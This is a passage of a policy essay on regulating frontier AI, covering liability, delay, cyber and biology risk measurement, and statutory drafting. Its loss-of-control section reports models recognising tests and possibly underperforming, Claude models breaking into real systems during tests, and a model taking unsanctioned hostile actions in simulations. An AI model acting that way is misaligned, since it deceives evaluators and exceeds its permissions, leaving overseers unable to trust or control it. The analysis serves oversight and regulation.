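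Courts award compensation for deaths even though it has never been a full remedy. The bigger problem is damages beyond what a company can pay. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the loss would be $14.2 trillion, far more than any developer or insurer could pay. In the worst cases, there may be no working courts, or nobody left to sue.

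The problem appears well below that scale. Suppose a company has assets of $30 billion, and a $1 billion safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $300 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The measure saves society an expected $3 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than $30 billion, so its own expected saving is only $300 million a year, which gives it a financial reason not to adopt the measure.

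Ordinary negligence law makes this worse because a victim must usually prove that the developer failed to take an established precaution. Weil expects that a developer that had done all the standard testing would escape liability if someone bypassed its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards would probably fail.

Supporters of strict liability would remove that obstacle. American courts already hold people liable without proof of carelessness for "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend this rule to advanced AI. He cites the July breaches by OpenAI's models, which affected at least four services. OpenAI took nearly a week to connect the breaches to its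 own work. Under his proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either.

Under this rule, juries would not have to study frontier research to decide what reasonable care looks like, and state legislatures could adopt it without waiting for Congress. It also partly addresses the objection that money can't undo a death, because a company that expects to pay will take precautions before anyone dies. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage, so stolen data and financial losses may not qualify. He also does not claim that it settles worries about human extinction.

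Strict liability alone would not change the $30 billion company's decision, because the company still cannot lose more than it has. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the larger risk. In one of his examples, a system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part. The injured participants could recover ordinary damages, and the court would add a sum because the system had shown that it would deceive people to reach its goal.

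In the earlier example, suppose near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes and the safety measure halves both. The company would then expect one fewer near miss a year. If courts charged $3 billion for each near miss, the measure would save the company $3 billion, so it would spend the $1 billion. If near misses were only ten times as common, each award would have to be $30 billion to save the company as much, and that is everything it owns. Weil accepts this limit, calculating that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but with ten warnings they probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

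Near misses may be scarcest in the cases that matter most because, as Weil acknowledges, an AI system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. When a developer releases a model's weights, he thinks courts might hold it liable for harm from a modified copy, but not for helping competitors catch up and rush out dangerous products of their own. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that never happened, which is as hard for judges as it is for auditors.

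Weil nonetheless prefers liability to detailed safety rules, because developers know more than regulators and nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe. That is a good argument against writing a fixed list of techniques into law, but a weaker one against a duty to test and a power to delay, because legislators can create both without knowing in advance which techniques work. For the most extreme risks, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as with new medicines, if near misses turned out to be rare.

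Strict liability is therefore most useful for harms that a company can pay for, including many that fall below the thresholds in SB 53. For harms that nobody can pay for or undo, it can supplement but not replace rules that apply before release. Anthropic seems to have moved toward such rules. Weil reports that in 2024 Anthropic asked California to focus on deterrence and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Its recent draft bill would let a judge halt a release before any harm occurs.

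### When precautions are hard to reverse too

Delaying a model can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would speed up the discovery of a cancer drug by a year, the deaths the drug would have prevented in that year are as permanent as deaths caused by a cyberattack. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and switching from fossil fuels to nuclear power brings its own irreversible risks. He concludes that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to compare the likely losses from each option.

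In the two-period example, the value of waiting already excludes the benefits lost in the first period. If delay also caused a permanent loss, such as lives that a later release couldn't save, the regulator should subtract that too. If this additional loss were more than 5, immediate release would be the better choice even if the harm lasted ten periods. Irreversibility can therefore be an argument for precaution, but it sometimes favours release.

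Regulation itself may also be hard to undo. Officials could extend a supposedly temporary pause for as long as they remained concerned, and progress in controlling AI might be slow enough to keep them concerned for decades. Their remit could also grow. If the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million in three years. A regulator that wanted to control every model of that ability would then start with a few companies and end up supervising universities and small firms in dozens of countries. No sharp line separates AI from other software, which would make it easy to expand the remit further.

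This objection is strong against a broad agency with no end date, but weaker against a law like SB 53. The law's 10^26 threshold stays fixed when developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, so models that fall below it are not covered. Pressure to expand the law would come later, when legislators noticed the gap. They could lower the threshold, but that would take a public vote, and a later legislature could reverse it.

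Even so, laws are harder to repeal in practice than on paper, because agencies acquire staff and budgets, and some companies come to depend on the rules for their business. A drafter can reduce this risk by making the precaution expire. An order to hold back a release could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator showed a court new evidence, and any wider remit could require a new vote after five years. A useful safeguard could lapse during a political deadlock, but unlike the publication of model weights, this can be reversed, because the legislature can restore the law.

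The remaining objection is that people learn to control a technology mostly by using it, so preventing powerful AI from being built would also prevent them from learning how to make it safe. This objection, which raises Hanemann's question about where information comes from, is strong against a general ban on development. It is much weaker against a short delay in publishing a model's weights, because during the delay researchers can study the model, selected users can try it, and the developer can fix careless mistakes it already knows how to avoid.

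## Measuring the risk in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control

Delaying or limiting a model's release helps only if someone can find out in the meantime how dangerous the model is. SB 53's casualty and $1 billion thresholds don't include a method for measuring that danger. Evaluators can't observe a catastrophe in advance, so they run tests, such as whether a model can break into a simulated company, and infer the potential harm from the results.

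Measuring these risks usually takes four steps. Evaluators first choose a scenario, such as a gang locking a company's files and demanding a ransom. They then write a risk model, which splits the scenario into quantities they can multiply: the number of attempts a year, the share that succeed and the damage from each success. Next, they look for an indicator, meaning a test score that tracks one of those quantities. Finally, they set a trigger level, the score at which the developer's extra duties begin.

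*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* works through these steps for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Developers already have their own triggers, but outsiders can hardly compare them. OpenAI's cyber triggers depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs. OpenAI put the model in its "High" risk class and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten runs, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's safety policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

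### From $1 billion to a test score

The paper's cyber calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which it divides among ten kinds of attack. One of them is ransomware aimed at large companies. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion. It then supposes that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through an online service. Criminals make 10% more attempts, and the extra attempts succeed 60% of the time, a rate based on the six successes in ten runs. The added harm is:

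0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The same calculation for the other nine kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. The paper then adjusts this total for how the developer releases the model.

| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | $67.9 billion |
| Public online access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
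| Access for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The order of the rows is plausible, but the amounts are much less certain, as the paper acknowledges. The split among ten kinds of attack, the 10% increase and the effect of each form of release are educated guesses. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

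The ransomware estimate alone could change a great deal. Its 60% success rate comes from a simulated network. The paper also multiplies estimated chances of success for each phase of a ransomware attack and gets 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. But the calculation assumes the model doesn't help existing criminals. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion, for a total of $32 billion.

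The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. This assumption matters most for phishing, scams and ordinary malware, which make up most of the total and which automated defences are best at catching. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from these common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

A more basic problem is that the result barely depends on the test. A model that failed all ten runs would still be assigned $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from common attacks, and the simulated network has no effect on that part of the estimate. Every model in the comparison is therefore far above $1 billion, so the calculation can't show where to put the trigger. It also compares a yearly total with a statutory figure for a single incident. By the paper's own account, most of its total comes from small crimes that would never meet SB 53's threshold.

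So the paper instead justifies its trigger on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the whole simulated attack, and that the first success marks a real change in ability. Extra duties could sensibly begin there. But the trigger is a judgement about capability, and a drafter shouldn't present it to a legislature as another form of the $1 billion threshold.

For the trigger, the paper fixes the number of test runs in advance and gives the model a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without a fixed budget, a developer could keep a model under the trigger by stopping the test early, because raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

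To avoid basing a decision on one lucky run, the paper computes a confidence interval for the success rate and requires its lower end to be above zero. This precaution has no effect, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero with the method the paper chose. A threshold of 5% would require three successes in ten runs. Ten runs are also too few to conclude that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten, compared with about 4% for 30 runs.

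### Simulated break-ins and real damage

Security specialists call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. The paper's calculation uses a range called The Last Ones, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed fewer than two on average, though on a smaller budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in early 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. A range is a better indicator than a quiz about hacking because the model has to link many steps together, and failing any step ends the attack.

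On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder cyber range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through them. The models had to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

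According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A statute that named a particular range as its test would have gone out of date just as quickly. Zero Energy also can't show how far ahead the two newest models are, since both have perfect scores.

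The test left out many of the obstacles an attacker would normally face. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. AISI intended the models to break into the network's outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

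Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attacker has a 10% chance of gaining the foothold the models were given by accident, and then a 20% chance of finishing before a security team steps in. An attacker using a model with a perfect score on the range would then have a 2% chance of success per attempt. But 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 and succeed against about 20 companies. If each lost $4 million, the damage would be about $80 million. Each of the two invented percentages could be several times too high or too low, and the range provides no evidence about either.

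The range also does not measure damage. The models' task ended when they recovered an administrator's password data, which by itself destroys nothing. The loss in a real attack depends on what the intruder does next, whether the victim has backups and how long its business is interrupted. In the risk model, a range provides evidence about the chance of success, while estimates of the damage per success have to come from insurers and accident records.

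Some of the omissions make the result understate the risk. AISI considers the result a minimum, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner could improve performance. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company with old software and no security team might be easier to attack than Zero Energy.

Developers publish their own cyber results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but the results are often hard to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, but it used its own software and ran only a selection of the tasks. The best published score on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%. The difference could come from the model, the task selection or the software, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* omits OpenAI's figure. To get comparable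 results, a regulator would have to prescribe the tasks, the software and the budget, or run the test itself.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same kind of risk model but doesn't set a trigger. Analysts can correct their estimates of cybercrime risk using records of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks by small groups have been too rare to provide similar data, so experts can estimate how likely one would be to succeed but can't test those estimates.

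The risk model multiplies the chances of passing each stage of an attack, so help with an easy stage has a limited effect. If half of all would-be attackers can already pass the planning stage, perfect advice can at most double their overall chance of success. If only one in 100 can manage the practical laboratory work, help with that stage could multiply the overall chance by as much as 100. Written tests mostly cover knowledge and planning. Leading AI models scored about 52% on one test of virology laboratory troubleshooting in spring 2026, compared with about 22% for human experts, but a high score doesn't prove that a beginner using the same model could do the laboratory work.

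In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

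Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

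The trial found no significant difference, but so few participants finished that a moderate effect is still possible, though a very large one is unlikely. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the much lower completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting that change would have required roughly 900 people.

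Anthropic has used a twofold improvement as a warning level in its trials of biological planning, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests the same figure for a future trigger. The largest public trial can't establish whether models in 2025 had reached that level, because its interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes twofold.

It is even weaker evidence about models released since. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may well make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles were practical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what careful handling looks like. Better text answers alone might not remove these obstacles, but cameras, live guidance and laboratory robots could. Hong and colleagues warn against using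 their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial could also have underestimated the danger at the time, because four in ten of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, and a determined attacker might use the tools better. Or it could have overestimated the danger, because it provided a working laboratory and left out obtaining materials, which an attacker would have to manage alone.

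A trial can measure how much AI multiplies the chance of an attack, but the chance without AI remains a matter of expert opinion, so even a precise multiplier would not settle whether a risk is "material" under SB 53. Suppose 100 untrained people a year tried to make a weapon, and AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, that would mean one extra attack every 25 years on average, compared with one every 25,000 years if the chance were one in a million.

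Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one covers helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

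These are judgements rather than measurements. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that the higher one, read literally, already covered "many models", because they gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons. Anthropic thought this reading did not reflect the danger it had in mind, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an updated version of that threshold. A company can revise its own wording when a literal reading gives an unwelcome result, but a court might have to apply a statute as written.

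The safeguards around a model need measuring as well. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests. An assessment that assumed the filters were working would have underestimated the risk during that time, however good its tests of the model were.

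### Why loss of control is hardest to measure

A cyber or biology test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. For loss of control, evaluators also need to know whether a model will cause harm when nobody has told it to. Such harmful behaviour may be very rare, and a model capable of deceiving its developer may not show it during a test.

Rare events require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a million runs, an evaluator needs about three million runs without a case. This calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. If it detects a test and acts differently, more runs without a case provide very little evidence about ordinary use.

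There is evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted by Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The problem extends to biology. In Anthropic's trials, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 improved their scores 1.97-fold, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The later model may have been worse at the task, or it may have recognised the trial and held back. The small difference could also be chance.

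A model that mistakes the real world for a test can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A model may therefore behave well in a test only because it is being tested, or behave badly partly because it believes nothing is real.

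Simulated tests are still useful for comparing models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took hostile actions outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did under the same conditions, which is a good reason to examine the newer model more closely. But a regulator can't infer from the simulated rate how often the model would do this in real use, because AISI chose scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour and turned off the filters meant to block it.

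Even counting past events is difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It later found a fourth in a set of records it had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no further case as serious. The rate is one in 47,000 using the first search's three cases, but one in 120 million using all four cases and the wider search. The wider search included many records in which no break-in was possible, so a law that relied on incident rates would have to specify the denominator.

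### An argument in place of a measurement

No test gives the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, so Anthropic's August report makes a structured argument. It claims, among other things, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company considers it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

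Phrases like these can cover very different levels of risk. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 70% chance that the precautions work, the chance that the model is badly misaligned and the precautions fail is 0.3%. If the phrases mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, or 15 times as high. A regulator that receives such an argument could at least ask the developer to put a range of numbers on each claim.

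Anthropic asked the evaluation group METR to review the argument. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

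METR's reason matters as much as its verdict, because safeguards may keep working as models improve, but the next model could have the capability that current ones lack. A regulator should therefore treat "low risk" as a finding about particular models on a particular date. Anthropic's own rating for this risk had already risen from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. Outside reviewers with limited access can find weaknesses in a developer's argument more easily than they can confirm the developer's facts.

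Some proposals avoid the problem by measuring a condition that could lead to a loss of control, such as AI speeding up its own development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes extra duties when a developer's models improve at five times their earlier rate for at least three months. Using a combined score from many tests, it calculates that Anthropic's models gained about 43.6 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the proposed threshold.

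The paper derives the fivefold figure from OpenAI's policy and argues that it matches Anthropic's, which refers to a doubled rate of progress over a year. Both produce one extra year's worth of progress, but a developer can meet one threshold without meeting the other. A developer that kept improving at 2.7 times the old rate would gain 1.7 extra years of progress in 12 months and never reach the fivefold trigger. Anthropic's version would cover this case, provided that AI had plausibly caused much of the acceleration. A legislature that adopted the fivefold rule as a common minimum would be choosing the laxer of the two.

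Companies and reviewers can also disagree about Anthropic's version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is hard to judge partly because Anthropic's best tests of research tasks no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

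### Who sets the tests

Most frontier laws leave these choices to developers. SB 53, for example, penalises a company only for breaking its own framework, not for choosing a weak one. An earlier METR survey, cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found capability thresholds, though not necessarily numerical ones, in nine of 12 published company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

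The assessment compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. This is less true of risk analysis, where the best commitments combined would score only 39%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, and a statute with a fixed list of domains would do little to correct that.

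The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weakness in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which ties testing, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining it. There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or self-improving AI, and the institute considers even the methods for cyber and weapons capabilities unsettled. OpenAI would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the methods later with the companies it would be testing. Regardless of how the statute is worded, the center and those companies would then decide what counts as dangerous.

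The institute also worries about timing. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the tests meant to replace them may take years to develop, leaving neither in force in the meantime. A drafter could avoid this gap by keeping state duties in force for each domain until a federal test for it exists. The public body should also keep the final say over what the tests contain, even though much of the expertise is inside the companies.

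Risk measurements would become ready for use in law at different times in the three domains. In cybersecurity, a regulator can already require a test under fixed conditions that gives repeatable results about what a model can do. Those results are enough to trigger safeguards or a closer inspection, but not to find that a model will probably cause more than $1 billion of damage, because the chance of getting past real defenders and the resulting loss still have to be estimated.

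In biology, a trial can measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, but trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, when newer models were already available. A statute could fund regular trials, which could also be used to check whether quicker tests predict practical success. Until then, a developer or regulator that treats a model as dangerous in biology is acting out of caution, and the law should allow that without requiring proof of a measured effect.

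Loss of control is the hardest of the three risks to measure. Evaluators can compare models in simulations and count known incidents, but they can't turn either into a credible probability of catastrophe. If a legal duty applied only after someone had shown that probability to be high, it would probably never apply. However, regulators can check whether a developer monitors its agents, how quickly it notices when an agent exceeds its permissions, and whether someone can stop that agent. A law can set requirements for each of these without waiting for an agreed measure of the risk.

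## Writing the clause: lists, general tests and powers to update

A statute has to state which risks it covers, even when nobody can yet measure them well. A drafter can do this in three ways. A closed list names the covered risks. A general test sets criteria, such as size or irreversibility, and covers any risk that meets them. A delegated power lets an agency define the covered risks within limits that the legislature sets.

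American drug law uses a list, a power to update it and a general test. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists the drugs it restricts. By the early 1980s, chemists were altering listed molecules slightly and selling the results legally. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general list a new drug temporarily, on about a month's notice, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Two years later Congress added a general test for substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. Chemists have testified on both sides of trials over what "similar" means.

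A list of AI risks is more likely to fail because a new danger appears, or because a lawyer argues that a known danger falls just outside the wording, than because a developer redesigns a model to avoid the list. Developers can't change a model's dangers as easily as a chemist can alter a molecule.

### Certainty, gaps and court challenges

A closed list gives developers the most certainty. A company can assign a team to each danger, and a regulator can check that the company has assessed each one. Anthropic's draft federal bill takes this approach. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the bill's list of three dangers leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers.

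A gap in this list would matter more than a gap in SB 53's because the draft would let no federal agency except the Commerce Department halt a model. If a model helped someone make nerve gas, the federal government might have no way to stop its release. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A drafter who wants the certainty of a closed list can limit the damage from omissions by stating that agencies keep their existing powers over anything the list leaves out.

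A general test covers new dangers without an amendment to the law. If models became able to cripple the banking system in a way no legislator had imagined, the test would cover that danger as soon as the likely harm was large enough. But developers would have to search for dangers without knowing where to stop, and two honest companies could reach different answers about the same model.

Vague criteria are also open to constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts can strike down a penal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, runs this risk. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or can take actions capable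 of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A researcher might not know whether a system could disempower humanity until it was finished, and perhaps not even then. The same test would be much easier to defend if meeting it only meant that a developer had to write an assessment. Drafters can therefore use a broad test for light duties and more exact wording for prohibitions and penalties.

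The usual answer to technological change is to let an agency define the class. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours private verification of AI companies, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won’t work". But agencies can also be slow. The July FRONTIER Act gives its new under secretary 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules. Congress can sometimes write a bill faster than that. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the Great American AI Act draft and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act. Passing a bill takes longer, and the FRONTIER Act was still not law more than four months after its introduction.

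An agency's definition of "catastrophic risk" is more likely to survive in court if Congress expressly gives the agency power to define the term. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress left the term vague and expected the Commerce Department to fill in the meaning, a judge could substitute another one. If Congress granted an express power, the court would mainly check whether the department had stayed within the limits of that power and given good reasons.

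US telecommunications law provides a useful precedent. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to decide periodically which services count as "universal service", and listed factors it must consider, such as whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety. The Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the scheme in 2025, partly because these factors limited the agency's discretion. An AI statute could likewise require a regulator to consider a risk's size, reach, ease of repetition and difficulty of recovery.

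Even a well-worded clause will fail if the agency has no staff to apply it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill gives nearly all its duties to the under secretary but has no section establishing an office. The earlier Great American AI Act draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. A hostile administration could also use the power to update the list to shorten it. A legislature can guard against this by putting the best-understood dangers in the statute and letting the agency add to them but not remove any.

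### Europe's combination

The EU AI Act starts with a general test for systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

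This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a gang's 1,000 small break-ins could qualify together. But without a minimum, a lawyer can't say whether a risk of 40 deaths would be enough.

The word "specific" creates another difficulty. Suppose only the best models of 2025 could write convincing phishing emails in 20 languages, and by 2027 any free model can do it. A developer could then argue that the danger is no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities, although more people can now cause it. The summary of METR's (2025) sample framework for companies describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm" to the same public interests. That wording is easier to use and avoids the problem, but it would also cover dangers that frontier models do little to increase.

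The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the test more concrete. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, public mental health and democratic processes.

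To help identify these other risks, the Code describes six features that contribute to a risk being systemic.

| Feature in the Code | Meaning | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's abilities, or appears only in very able models | None |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as more people and businesses use the model | Scope |
| High velocity | The harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond | None |
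| Compounding or cascading | One harm sets off others | Scope |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Recovery takes extraordinary effort, or never happens | Irreversibility |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionately large harm | Size |

American definitions have no equivalent of the velocity feature, and adding one would improve them. A bank that is losing $1 billion over a year can stop most of the loss after the first bad month, but nobody has time to intervene when a fault drains the same amount from accounts in ten minutes. Cascading effects also matter because a power failure that shuts down water pumps and hospitals does more damage than an estimate for the power company alone would show.

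The Code doesn't list ease of repetition as a separate feature, although reach and asymmetry cover part of it. It also doesn't weight the six features or specify how many a risk needs, so developers could disagree about whether a fast but fully reversible harm is systemic. The main advantage of combining a list with a general test is that this uncertainty affects only additional risks, because the four named risks apply regardless.

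Harmful manipulation is on the European list but not in SB 53 or the July FRONTIER Act. The Code covers models that help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Adding it to an American list would achieve little unless the drafter also added a new kind of harm to the size threshold, because a manipulated election may kill nobody and destroy no property. A US law would also face free-speech objections. Companies that operate in Europe may already do much of what such a law would require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside those for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control.

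The AI Act also delegates power to the Commission, mainly over which models the Act covers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can raise or lower that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments veto the change. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or reach justify this, so a company can't be sure of escaping the rules by stopping just short of it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt.

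### Which models and companies are covered

The American proposals use a mixture of computing power, training cost, revenue and spending.

| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test | Power to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
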